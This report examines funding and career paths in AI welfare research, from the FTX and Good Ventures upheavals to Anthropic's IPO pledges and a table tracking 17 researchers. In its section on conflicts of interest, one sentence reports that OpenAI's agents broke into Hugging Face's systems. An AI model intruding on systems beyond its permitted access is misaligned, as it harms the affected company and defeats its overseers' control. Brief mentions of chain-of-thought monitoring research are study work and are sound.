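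In its 2025 call for applied work, Longview Philanthropy asked for proposals to support independent researchers and suggested a dedicated think tank or similar organization. A year later it was still looking for organizations that could offer them office space, logistical help, contacts and supervision. Its own program helps a little, since the NYU summit brings fellows together once a year and a referral to a host institution could give them daily colleagues. Someone who values independence may resent the referral, but for a recent graduate it could be the most valuable part of the award.

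Other programs try to reduce isolation at lower cost. *Apply for the Digital Minds Fellowship* advertised a week in Cambridge in August 2026 for 15 people, who would each get a mentor and an invitation to a two-day strategy workshop. The organizers admitted that promising questions are harder to find than in AI safety and that "career paths are less clear". Neuromatch's *AI Sentience Scholars* matches early-career researchers with mentors, in other countries if necessary. One scholar, a PhD student in Germany, is working on a computational model of personhood with supervisors Guillaume Dumas and Jonathan Simon. That program is part-time, so it suits someone who already has a salary or a student stipend.

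Renewal is a harder problem than isolation. Longview's two rounds both closed in July. If it holds another in July 2027, someone who started a one-year fellowship that January would have to reapply after about six months of work, probably before publishing anything. Their funding would end in December, and a slow decision could leave them without money for several months. A third round isn't certain. When the first one opened, Freitas-Groff (posting as zdgroff) described a "hits-based approach" of trying many things to see which succeed, and could imagine the strategy changing in many directions. If Longview decided to spend more on lawyers, for example, a good researcher might lose funding.

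Fellows can save for a gap, but they have to set aside a lot. The fellow in the earlier example, with $77,000 left to spend, could cover just under six weeks at the same standard of living by saving a tenth of it, and three months by saving a fifth. Many stipend recipients can't claim unemployment benefits, because no employer has paid into the system for them. A two-year award avoids much of this trouble, since the fellow has time to publish before applying again. Longview's career development fellowships can also pay for time between two roles, though a person would need to win one before the gap began.

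A fiscal sponsor can withhold tax and sometimes arrange group health insurance, but it usually can't offer scientific supervision or lend money between grants. A university can also offer colleagues, a library and an ethics board that can approve studies of human participants. Many journals expect such approval for surveys like Sentience Institute's, and independent researchers may have to pay a commercial board for it.

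Visas may determine which version of the fellowship suits people who want to work abroad. A foundation that sends someone a stipend isn't their employer and normally can't sponsor a work visa, while a university that hires the fellow often can. An Indian or Brazilian neuroscientist who wants to spend two years in the United States would probably need the university version. A citizen who already has good collaborators can take the stipend and work remotely. Longview also makes grants only in certain countries, listed on its application form.

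## What happens to jobs when a major funder changes course

Since 2022, one large funder with ties to the field has gone bankrupt, another has for more than a year declined to fund AI welfare research, and a third has handed its program to a different organization. The bankruptcy did the most damage, though mostly to people in neighboring fields. The refusal mattered more for AI welfare, and as far as outsiders can tell, it prevented new jobs from being created rather than ending existing ones.

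### FTX, November 2022

Fortune (2022) reported that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give away his entire fortune, which one estimate had put at more than $22 billion. In February 2022 the exchange's foundation opened the Future Fund to support projects on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. AI welfare wasn't an obvious part of its remit. In a comment on FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*, a reader asked why the fund had excluded nonhuman sentience.

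FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the fund's staff resigned the same day. They could no longer process grants and expected the fund to break many of its commitments. According to Philosophy News' *Cryptocurrency chaos affects academic grants*, the threatened projects included some in philosophy, mainly on AI, the long-term future and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources).

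People who had been awarded grants but not yet paid were in the worst position. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes a Cambridge doctoral candidate in the philosophy of computer science who dropped out because the funding never came. People who had already received their grants couldn't safely rely on the money, because American bankruptcy law can force the return of payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month, though it didn't mention the Future Fund's grantees directly. Some researchers tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarized by ABI (2023), an association of bankruptcy professionals.

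Cases of AI welfare researchers losing an existing job are hard to find. A list of the Future Fund's grants from July 2022 includes $700,000 for Rethink Priorities, which paused some hiring after FTX collapsed but announced no layoffs. The list also includes $15 million for Longview Philanthropy to make its own grants on nuclear weapons policy and other subjects. Longview, which now runs the field's main open calls, was therefore also exposed to FTX.

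FTX's collapse hurt Sentience Institute indirectly. In its November 2022 appeal, the institute warned that many other funders were "stretched thin" because FTX's former grantees were now applying to them too. Earlier that year it had turned away at least ten applicants it would have been thrilled to hire, and it now had less chance of finding the money for them. In July 2022 it had also begun regular calls among organizations working on digital minds, but by late 2023 it was reconsidering them because interest had declined since FTX fell.

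FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Anthropic accounted for $500 million, leaving roughly $30 million for the others. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from people affected by the collapse. It recommended $753,162 for individuals' career transitions and listed its support for affected organizations separately. The $753,162 was about 15 times what the FTX Future Fund had awarded one person for six months of AI safety research ($50,000). Because the money was for career transitions, it may have helped some people leave their projects rather than finish them.

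The rescue also left the remaining grantees more dependent on Open Philanthropy and its main donor.

### Good Ventures, June 2024 to October 2025

That donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on recommendations from Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell.

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. It didn't name the sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin", since each one took its leaders' time and energy. It took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and said the decision was not a judgment on the value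 of the work.

In *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Berger (2024), gave research on the moral status of digital minds as an example of a possible new focus area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Good Ventures refused to start a new program, so it is misleading to say that it left digital minds, although a commenter on the post listed the subject alongside wild animal and invertebrate welfare.

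Open Philanthropy had made individual grants on the subject before. Longterm Wiki's pages *Université de Montréal* and *Mila* record $210,552 for the university and $237,931 for Mila, an AI institute in the same city. The two grants, about $448,000 in total, paid for postdoctoral researchers and students to work on AI consciousness and moral status. Posts like these disappear when a funder of this size won't consider a subject, and most of the people who would have held them never find out.

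The decision probably had some effect on existing staff. Good Ventures notified the grantees it was dropping, and Berger apologized to them for the surprise, but neither published a list. The decision ended support for Rethink Priorities' work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Later that year, a Rethink Priorities staff member wrote that the institute had probably also lost significant funding for digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. Some replacement money had arrived, but without long-term commitments.

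Moskovitz gave his reasons in the comments on Berger's post. He said that money was not the scarce resource, and that each unusual cause also took up his energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress. He had cut the areas where he had the least conviction and expected the most trouble. He first suggested that work on digital minds encourages people to think AI safety is about machines waking up, as in the *Terminator* films, but withdrew the remark after readers took it as an argument against the research. He wrote that he considered digital minds to be within the circle of moral concern and hoped a different funder would support the work and help explain it to the public. He noted that the subject did not yet need much money.

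Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, was the main critic. He argued that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for not believing in the work or not wanting to be associated with it. He doubted that research on digital minds would cause serious embarrassment, and thought a community that plans to control AI systems has gone wrong if it won't ask whether they matter morally. He also pointed out that the answer could affect technical choices in AI safety. Habryka had a personal stake, since Good Ventures would no longer fund his organization either. But another commenter made the related point that most of the recent bad press was about areas Good Ventures was still funding.

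Moskovitz accepted part of the criticism and rejected the rest. He didn't think he could separate himself from what his grantees did, and he would rather miss some good opportunities than keep answering for choices he hadn't made. This is a reasonable position for a donor, but it means that researchers with good publication records can still lose their jobs if the donor gets tired of defending the subject.

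Nobody replaced Good Ventures immediately. Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk" and asked interested donors to get in touch. Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund announced their joint call 11 months later, in May 2025. A researcher whose six-month grant ended in the summer of 2024 would have needed another income for most of a year before applying. The field kept growing, though, and Eleos found enough other donors to start up in 2024.

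On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy added that Good Ventures was now open to supporting digital-minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy hadn't yet decided which of its teams would handle the subject or whether to hold an open call, and it didn't explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind. It also played down the news because it was by then directing more money from other donors. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* described its work with those donors as a major change of direction and reported early success.

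### The Navigation Fund's transfer to Astera

There is little public information about the third change. The Navigation Fund, a foundation financed by the billionaire Jed McCaleb, funds AI safety, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes. It also helped finance the 2025 fellowships. Longview Philanthropy now notes on its page for the fellowships that the Navigation Fund has transferred this work to the Astera Institute "to continue its development", but gives no date or further reason.

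The donor stayed the same after the transfer. McCaleb also founded Astera, and Seemay Chou leads Astera's foundation while chairing the Navigation Fund. The same people can therefore decide how much money AI welfare gets from either organization. This makes an abrupt end to existing grants less likely than if an unrelated funder had taken over, but it also means applicants can't treat the two as separate sources of money.

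In February, McCaleb and Chou (2026) announced in *Sharpening Astera's focus* that Astera would concentrate on intelligence (both biological and artificial) and the life sciences. Astera was also narrowing its residency program to people and ideas where it has in-house expertise and a long-term commitment. The announcement did not mention digital sentience. Research on AI consciousness could fit under "intelligence", and Astera's large neuroscience program could employ some of the same scientists. A project on legal protections for AI systems, or on public attitudes, would fit less easily.

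Astera also promises that its time and funds "will never go toward journal publications", because it wants to find other ways of sharing science. A philosopher or psychologist who hopes to become a professor may need those publications. It is unclear whether the rule applies to grants Astera took over from the Navigation Fund, or whether a researcher could write a journal paper in their own time.

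No fellow or organization is publicly known to have lost money because of the transfer. Anyone who won a two-year fellowship in 2025 would want to know which funder has committed to the second year. Longview ran the 2026 call in its own name, so for new applicants Longview in effect stepped in.

### Who pays now

Longview's own grants are only partly public. Its notice on Granted AI named Eleos, MATS, the Future Impact Group, and New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy as places where donations could be useful. The notice was an appeal for money, so it doesn't prove that all four received any.

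The Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had about $200 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Polaris Ventures*. A later entry, *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026), puts its 2025 grants at around $30 million and lists New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program among past recipients. The organization says it deploys up to $100 million a year, but this includes investments as well as grants, and covers AI governance, animal welfare and several other subjects. It doesn't give a separate figure for AI welfare.

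| Funder | Where its money comes from | Known support for AI welfare work |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors it advises | University of Toronto; fellowships and projects from the 2025 call |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own assets, with past investments in Anthropic | New York University; a share of the 2025 call |
| Astera Institute and the Navigation Fund | Jed McCaleb | A share of the 2025 call |
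| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna, through Good Ventures | Rethink Priorities; earlier, Université de Montréal and Mila |
| Individual donors | Personal wealth | Rethink Priorities' consciousness model; small gifts to Eleos and events |

Coefficient Giving is potentially the largest of these, but it is unclear how much it has given to the field since Good Ventures reopened the subject. It has also begun running funds that pool several donors' money. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* lists two, one with $125 million for reducing lead exposure and another with $120 million for economic growth and related work. A similar fund for digital minds would make researchers less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna if the other donors' wealth came from different sources.

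### Shared donors, advisers and fortunes

Having three funders makes a researcher's job safer than having one only to the extent that the three would leave for different reasons. Suppose each has a 20% chance of stopping in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three stop in the same year is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all depend on the same donor or the same company's share price, it could be as high as 20%. The figure for most AI welfare posts is probably somewhere in between, but nobody has enough information to calculate it.

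The Navigation Fund and Astera are the clearest example of two funders with the same donor. Advisers can also link funders. Good Ventures relies on Coefficient Giving's staff, and donors to Longview's fund rely largely on Zach Freitas-Groff's judgment. When the 2025 call opened, Freitas-Groff, an economist, noted being one of only a few grantmakers on digital sentience and having no background in philosophy or computer science. If an adviser loses interest in studies of public opinion, for example, several donors may stop funding such studies at once, even though none has changed their mind.

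Some funders are also linked, less visibly, through their investments. Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds. Moskovitz also invested early, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki. Jaan Tallinn led the first of the two rounds. He is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported Sentience Institute. A fall in AI shares could therefore leave all three funders with less to give, even though their staff and priorities differ. McCaleb's fortune came mostly from cryptocurrency, so it depends on a different market, though technology shares and cryptocurrencies often fall together.

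Outsiders can't check how far Longview's donors overlap with the others, because Longview reports on its private funds only to the donors themselves. An applicant could instead ask an employer which of its other donors would probably have lost money too if its largest donor lost half their wealth.

### What Anthropic's listing has and hasn't paid for

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its charitable promises are far larger than anything the field has seen. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes in detail the three channels they come through.

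| Channel | Promised amount | How firm it is | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on November 23 | Anthropic has already put the shares into the fund | No timetable |
| Employees' gifts and the company's match | About $23 billion in pledged shares, plus about $53 billion in matches, at $95 a share | About half of the staff take part | Mostly from spring 2027 |
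| Founders' personal pledges | 80% of seven founders' shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price | Voluntary and revocable | Up to a year after the listing |

The amounts change with the share price, which fell by almost 10% in the two sessions after the first day of trading. The value of the founders' pledges has changed even more. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued them at $79.4 billion in October, before the listing, using the latest private share price. A charity that based its hiring plan on either number would be gambling heavily on the stock market.

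Very little of this money has reached charities. Outside the three channels, Anthropic has pledged $50 million to a fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter and two similar causes. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to research and action on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a program that places early-career workers at nonprofits. It gave $40 million to an advocacy group for AI safeguards, which counts as policy spending rather than charity. None of these announced gifts is for AI welfare.

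The founders haven't decided who will receive their donations. According to Sataua, the Public Benefit Fund may support nonprofits or send money directly to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. Money from either source could still go to AI welfare, but an AI welfare organization has no more reason to count on it than a malaria charity does.

Anthropic's employees are probably the best hope. Many of them know the subject because the company has its own welfare program, and each can decide to give without persuading a board. If a long-serving employee gave Rethink Priorities shares worth $500,000 and the company's three-to-one match went there too, Rethink Priorities would receive $2 million, as much as it wanted for the entire department that studies AI welfare through the end of 2026. A few gifts of this size could transform the field. On November 23, the company's fund, the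 employees' pledges and the match were together worth more than 50,000 times the cost of all the vetted proposals that Longview could not fund in 2025.

The gifts would not arrive in time for anyone whose contract ends this winter. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and that nonprofits were not counting on immediate donations. Some employees will put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on. Charities in global health and animal welfare are also seeking these gifts, and have far more fundraisers than Eleos or Sentience Institute can afford.

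Anthropic supports some AI welfare research directly. Caviola and colleagues reported that the company planned to work on model welfare with some participants in its safety fellowship. But those fellows work with the company, so the program brings little income to independent organizations.

Money from Anthropic's growth may already reach those organizations through Macroscopic and other early investors. Their accounts don't show whether a given grant came from selling Anthropic shares, and a researcher may not know either.

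### Judging the company that made the donors rich

Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. The article was about AI safety, but the problem may be worse for AI welfare, where researchers judge Claude in particular and have fewer other donors.

A donor whose fortune depends on Anthropic shares could affect the research without interfering in it. Suppose an evaluator finds good evidence that a model suffers when it does a profitable kind of work. If Anthropic stopped selling that work, its shares might fall, and so might the fortune that funds the evaluator. Knowing this, the evaluator could choose a more cautious title or put off the experiment until after the next grant decision. A general fall in AI shares would shrink donations just when AI companies were likely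 to be hiring fewer people, so laid-off researchers would have trouble finding work at either nonprofits or companies.

The danger depends partly on what donors still own. Someone who has sold their Anthropic shares no longer loses money when the price falls, though they may still feel loyal to former colleagues. A charity that receives shares can sell them at once, but a foundation that keeps a large holding in Anthropic still has a financial interest in the company's success, even if no Anthropic employee has a say in its grants. Eleos's reported refusal of corporate donations may not cover money from such a foundation.

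Defenders of this money can point to work it has already paid for. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. An organization with less money might not have had the staff to do it. But the case is only partly reassuring, because Redwood was investigating OpenAI, and the known stake of Coefficient Giving's main donors is in Anthropic, a competitor. A better test would be whether a group funded by Anthropic's shareholders could publish a damaging report about Claude and still have its grant renewed.

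Refusing every donor with AI wealth would rule out many of the funders described above and probably several of the field's existing jobs. Other funders may be hard to find, since governments have shown little interest so far and most foundations have never considered AI welfare. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic going public. If he is even roughly right, the share of research money from AI fortunes will grow.

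Grant terms can reduce the dependence, though researchers will still want to be funded again. A three-year grant paid in full at the start protects a researcher's funding if the donor's shares fall the next year, and a written right to publish without the donor's approval lets the researcher report results the donor dislikes. An organization can also disclose which donors hold shares in a company whose models it tests, so that readers can judge for themselves.

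### What researchers gain from having few funders

Having few funders also has advantages. Someone with an unusual idea has few people to convince and doesn't have to wait for a government to fund research on machine consciousness. McCaleb and Chou make this case for philanthropy in general. They want to pay for work that is risky, slow or unpopular, and they think their technical knowledge lets them accept more uncertainty than other funders can. Open Philanthropy's response to the FTX collapse also shows what a large, flexible funder can do in an emergency.

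One commenter on Berger's post, however, considered the rapid flow of FTX grants into bad projects one of that funder's main harms, apart from its eventual bankruptcy. The commenter also thought that a few careful funders might be better at refusing harmful projects than many independent ones. If nine out of ten donors refuse a reckless project, the tenth can still fund it. In AI welfare, such a project might be a publicity campaign that claims today's chatbots are suffering and makes careful research look foolish by association. Moskovitz replied that more funders would share the work of explaining and defending grants, as well as the risk to their reputations.

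Having few funders can also mean that those funders are better informed. A general science foundation might send a proposal on AI preferences to a reviewer who thinks the question is absurd, while Longview's staff read such proposals every year. They can notice when two applicants plan the same experiment and introduce them to each other. But when a handful of people review most of the proposals, their blind spots can affect the whole field. Freitas-Groff's modesty about philosophy and computer science is to Longview's credit, but it is also a reason to want a second grantmaker with different training.

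Private donors' willingness to fund unusual questions is perhaps the most valuable of these advantages and the least dependable. They funded research on AI consciousness when few public bodies would consider it. But their freedom to choose what they fund also let Good Ventures rule out funding the subject in 2024 without consulting a review panel, then allow it again 16 months later.

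## Where researchers go after these jobs

Very few AI welfare researchers have publicly left a nonprofit. Kyle Fish, who moved from Eleos to Anthropic in 2024, is the only one with a clear next job in the field. Most other publicly named researchers are still in the same jobs, in several cases because they started only in 2025 or 2026.

### Seventeen careers

The table covers people who have done or led research at Eleos, Sentience Institute or Rethink Priorities' AI Cognition Initiative. It also includes Austin Meek, the only recipient of money from Longview's 2025 call who was easy to identify. Most details come from profiles on the MATS and Sentience Institute websites and from the Digital Minds Newsletter. "Still there" means the person was working or publishing with the organization in 2026.

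| Person | Before | AI welfare role | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Fish | Founder of biotechnology companies | Co-founder, Eleos | Anthropic |
| Robert Long | Fellow, Center for AI Safety | Co-founder and executive director, Eleos | Still there |
| Kathleen Finlinson | AI forecasting | Helped to launch Eleos | Unknown |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Managing director, Eleos | Still there |
| Patrick Butlin | Two institutes at Oxford | Senior research lead, Eleos | Still there |
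| Dillon Plunkett | Postdoc and Anthropic fellow | Chief scientist, Eleos | Still there |
| Jacy Reese Anthis | Sentience Politics, an advocacy group | Co-founder and researcher, Sentience Institute | Still there |
| Kelly Anthis | Sentience Politics | Co-founder and first executive director, Sentience Institute | Unknown |
| Janet Pauketat | Postdoc at Princeton | Research fellow, Sentience Institute | Still there |
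| Ali Ladak | Charity Entrepreneurship, a nonprofit | Researcher, Sentience Institute | Still there |
| Katerina Manoli | Research at several universities | Researcher, Sentience Institute | Unknown |
| Spencer Case | Fellow at Wuhan University | Research fellow, Sentience Institute | Unknown |
| Derek Shiller, Laura Duffy, Hayley Clatterbuck, Arvo Muñoz Morán | Unknown | Researchers, Rethink Priorities | Still there |
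| Austin Meek | PhD study and MATS | Grant from the 2025 call | Still funded, according to an undated page |

Grouped by type of employer, the 17 people came from and went to these places:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | 2 | 1 |
| University | 5 | 0 |
| Another nonprofit | 4 | 0 |
| Own company or organization | 1 | 0 |
| Left the field | Not applicable | 0 |
| Unknown | 5 | 4 |
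| Still in the role | Not applicable | 12 |

Only one of the five leavers has a known destination, which is far too few to calculate a rate. Anywhere from zero to four of the five could have left AI welfare, depending on what happened to the four people in the "unknown" row. Some of those four may not have left their jobs. Manoli was the lead author of a Sentience Institute paper in 2025, and Finlinson gave a joint interview with Long that year.

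People who leave are harder to find than people who arrive, because newsletters announce hires and employers tend to take down the profiles of former staff. About 19 people left Rethink Priorities in 2024, but it isn't publicly clear whether any had worked on digital minds. Someone who leaves AI consciousness research for a job in insurance is unlikely to announce it on a forum that funders read. Even public farewells can be guarded. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, he showed his post about it to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it.

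Two people came to Eleos from AI companies, Campbell from a job at OpenAI and Plunkett from a fellowship at Anthropic, and one left Eleos for an AI company. Five came from universities. None is known to have returned to a full-time university post, although three combined their AI welfare work with a doctorate.

### From Eleos to Anthropic

Fish co-founded the companies Alvea and Telis Bioscience before he worked on AI, and he also co-founded Eleos, according to MATS's *Kyle Fish*. Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* reported in October 2024 that he had joined Anthropic's alignment science team in mid-September. Eleos had become a registered charity only about two months before he joined.

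Fish's new job was very similar to his old one. He was to find out which capabilities would make an AI system worthy of moral consideration, how to recognize them, and what a company should do in response. Anthropic had no official view on these questions. Fish said so little work had been done that there was "low-hanging fruit on all fronts", and he was especially interested in experiments.

Fish worked on *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* before he joined Anthropic. The company had good reason to know of him, since according to Transformer it had paid for some of the early research that led to the report. 80,000 Hours introduced him as the first full-time AI welfare employee at any major AI company, so no other candidate had experience in the same role, but Fish had started something new three times before.

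The move gave him access that Eleos has to ask for. Caviola and colleagues list Anthropic's work on model welfare in 2025, including a fellowship program, welfare sections in its system cards and internal commitments about keeping promises. The company's early 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was eight pages long. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity while it switched back and forth between answers in apparent distress, and found patterns suggestive of panic and frustration.

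Carlsmith made a similar move from a funder. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his almost seven years at the foundation, where he joined and later led a team that examined the beliefs behind its choice of causes. He left at the end of October 2025 to help design Claude's character. He had written about the moral status of AI, but his new job wasn't primarily about AI welfare. Companies may want philosophers for several kinds of work, so a researcher who applies only for posts with "welfare" in the title could miss some openings.

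### From AI companies to Eleos

Campbell was assistant director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and then head of safety-critical AI at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. She then worked on policy at OpenAI, and in 2025 Eleos announced that it had hired her. None of her earlier jobs was in AI welfare. She has mostly managed people and shaped policy, and those skills would help her find another job if Eleos closed.

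Plunkett reached one of the most senior jobs in the field through a temporary research post and a company's fellowship. According to MATS's *Dillon Plunkett*, he studied philosophy at Harvard and stayed for a PhD in cognitive neuroscience. He was then a postdoc in the Subjectivity Lab and an Anthropic fellow. His research with collaborators on introspection in language models came out in 2025, and Eleos made him chief scientist in early 2026.

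His example should encourage people who worry that a fellowship at an AI company would commit them to working for one. It is less encouraging for junior staff at nonprofits, because Eleos hired its managing director, chief scientist and senior research lead from outside. That is natural for a new organization with no junior staff to promote, but nobody is yet known to have moved from a junior to a senior role at Eleos.

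### Two institutes that closed

Butlin worked at two Oxford institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, before joining Eleos. Oxford closed the first in 2024, and Caviola and colleagues recorded the closure of the second in 2025. Eleos announced a hire from Oxford that year, but it isn't clear whether Butlin moved because of the closure. Research posts at these institutes, which relied heavily on the same kinds of donors as small charities, were no more permanent than posts at those charities.

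Long was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute while he finished his PhD at New York University. He then went to the Center for AI Safety, where he worked on AI sentience and began a paper on introspection in language models. While there, he also published on the subject in several forms, including a blog post about how to react when a language model claims to be sentient. Anthropic then asked him for advice, which gave him a reason to build an organization.

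Butlin's and Long's careers suggest that a temporary post can lead to another job even if the institution closes, provided the researcher leaves with collaborators. The two had written their 2023 report on indicators of consciousness together, so when Long had money to hire, he already knew how Butlin worked. A fellow who spends two years working alone might write equally good papers but have no collaborators to contact about work.

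### A doctorate alongside the job

Sentience Institute has worked on AI welfare with its current staff for longer than the other two employers, so it should provide the best evidence of where researchers go after these jobs. Most of its researchers have stayed or combined the job with university study.

Jacy Reese Anthis is the clearest case. He worked at two animal advocacy organizations, co-founded the institute in 2017 and published a book on the end of animal farming in 2018. By 2023 he was also a doctoral student at the University of Chicago. Anthis (2024) lists at least three journal articles with institute colleagues between 2021 and 2023, each with a colleague as lead author. A doctoral student backed by a small institute has co-authors and data that many students lack. As a co-founder, though, he probably had more control over his time than an ordinary employee would.

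Manoli took the same route, though she was not a founder. She was on the nonprofit's staff while she was a doctoral student at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig, and later led the nonprofit's early paper on people's bonds with chatbots. A part-time or flexible nonprofit job can therefore add publications to a doctorate instead of delaying it. It is less clear that such a job can replace a postdoc, because none of the nonprofit's researchers is known to have gone on to a permanent university post.

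Other researchers' later careers are harder to trace. Case has a doctorate in philosophy and was a fellow at Wuhan University from 2019 to 2021 before he joined the institute. In 2023 he was about to publish a book on whether morality is real and was working on another about patriotism. If he has since left AI welfare, he may have wanted to return to these subjects, so his leaving wouldn't show that the job led nowhere.

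Kelly Anthis, the other co-founder, ran the institute for its first three years. According to Sentience Institute, she raised money, hired and managed staff, built the website, edited her colleagues' work and did research. She stepped down around the time the institute halved its spending, but no public source connects the two. A founder with that experience could work for almost any small nonprofit, but their résumé probably wouldn't look like an AI welfare researcher's.

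### What seems to help

Contact with AI developers is the explanation these careers best support. Fish had contact through the report, Plunkett had it through his fellowship, and Meek has collaborated with researchers at Anthropic. Newcomers can get some too, because Campbell invites her temporary fellows to help Eleos build relationships with the large developers. Contact doesn't make everyone leave, since Long had at least as much as Fish and stayed at Eleos. It may also partly reflect ability, because companies choose whom they talk to.

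Machine-learning skills matter more now than they did in 2024. Fish got his job without a background in the field, but it was the first job of its kind. A nonprofit researcher who applies to Anthropic today may compete with people who have already studied AI welfare there. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, November 2026) reports on whether AI models treat one another as things that can be harmed. The researchers tested five models in seven settings and published their code. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support another model that expressed distress, and it was more considerate toward other copies of Claude than toward competitors' models.

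Two of the three authors were in Anthropic's fellowship program and published under their own names, so early-career researchers don't necessarily have to choose between working at a company and building a public record. Readers may still be wary when a company's own researchers find that its model behaves most considerately. A similar result from Eleos or Rethink Priorities would be more convincing because they are independent of the company, and nonprofits can offer that independence to researchers who would otherwise go straight to a company.

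The same skills also qualify researchers for jobs in AI safety. Meek's earlier MATS project tested whether people can monitor an AI system by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Meek has also mentored in SPAR, another research training program, and done computational neuroscience. If funding for digital minds research ran out, Meek could apply for safety jobs with that experience. Fish's entry on the MATS site lists the safety topics of control, red-teaming and deception, though the list may describe Anthropic's mentors as a group.

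We can learn only a limited amount about AI welfare careers from AI safety researchers who live on individual grants. By Birnbaum's estimates, AI safety has at least 40 times as many researchers as AI welfare. A safety researcher whose grant ends can apply to many nonprofits and to teams at all the large AI companies. A high success rate among these researchers would be encouraging for Meek or Plunkett, who could take the same jobs, but would mean little for a philosopher of consciousness or a survey researcher. Follow-up surveys also tend to overstate success, because people who stayed in a field are easier to reach and more willing to answer. The surveys may also count someone on a third short grant as a success.

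The value of peer-reviewed papers is less certain. Sentience Institute's researchers have continued to publish, and Caviola and colleagues reported in early 2026 that CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, had accepted two of their papers. University departments and technology companies both hire from that field, but nobody in the table has yet used such papers to get another job. Two long reports had the most visible effect on careers, one by Butlin, Long and others in 2023 and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* in 2024. People at AI companies read them, and their authors knew one another well enough to start or join an organization. Anyone who wants a university career still needs peer-reviewed papers, because a hiring committee can't easily judge a report that no journal has reviewed.

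Mentors help, but there is no public case of someone going from a placement with an Eleos mentor to a job at Eleos. It is probably too early for one, since Campbell, Butlin and Plunkett were all mentoring MATS fellows in 2026. Fish is also listed as a MATS mentor. Fellows can therefore work directly with the few people who make hiring decisions. Even if a mentor's organization has no opening, a reference from that mentor could help with Longview or another employer. But the field is so small that most possible employers may also know about a poor placement, which can hurt a fellow's chances.

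### What may hold people back

An internal report does little to help its author find another job. The two successful reports were public and named their authors. An evaluator whose work becomes a page of a system card has to rely on references instead.

Short grants are harder to judge because nobody in the table is known to have lived on a series of them in AI welfare. The field's first large call closed in July 2025, so even a one-year fellow who began that autumn finished only recently, and a two-year fellow has most of a year left. Longview Philanthropy doesn't name the fellows on its program page, so outsiders can't track their careers. With a doctoral program and a second funder to fall back on, Meek is a poor guide to the typical case.

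Longview's 2025 call for career transition fellowships asked applicants for two to five paragraphs on what they might do afterwards, and its 2026 call asked for about 300 words. Applicants have good reason to sound confident about these plans, which may differ from what they end up doing. If Longview published what its first fellows were doing a year after their funding ended, future applicants would learn more from that than from job advertisements.

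A series of grants could become a dead end because someone who must reapply every year will tend to choose projects that finish in months. After three years, that person could have several small results but no large one, and no experience supervising anyone. These risks are plausible given how the grants work, but no career in the table confirms them yet.

Narrow expertise has so far hurt researchers' job prospects less than one might expect. Butlin specializes in whether AI systems could be conscious or have desires, which only a handful of employers will pay for. When his Oxford institutes closed or were about to, Eleos needed that expertise. Demand has also grown at companies. Transformer reported in 2024 that Google DeepMind was seeking a scientist to work on machine cognition and consciousness, and Longview wrote in 2026 that DeepMind and Anthropic had both hired people for such questions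 in the past year. Specialists' prospects could worsen quickly, though, if two or three employers lost interest at once.

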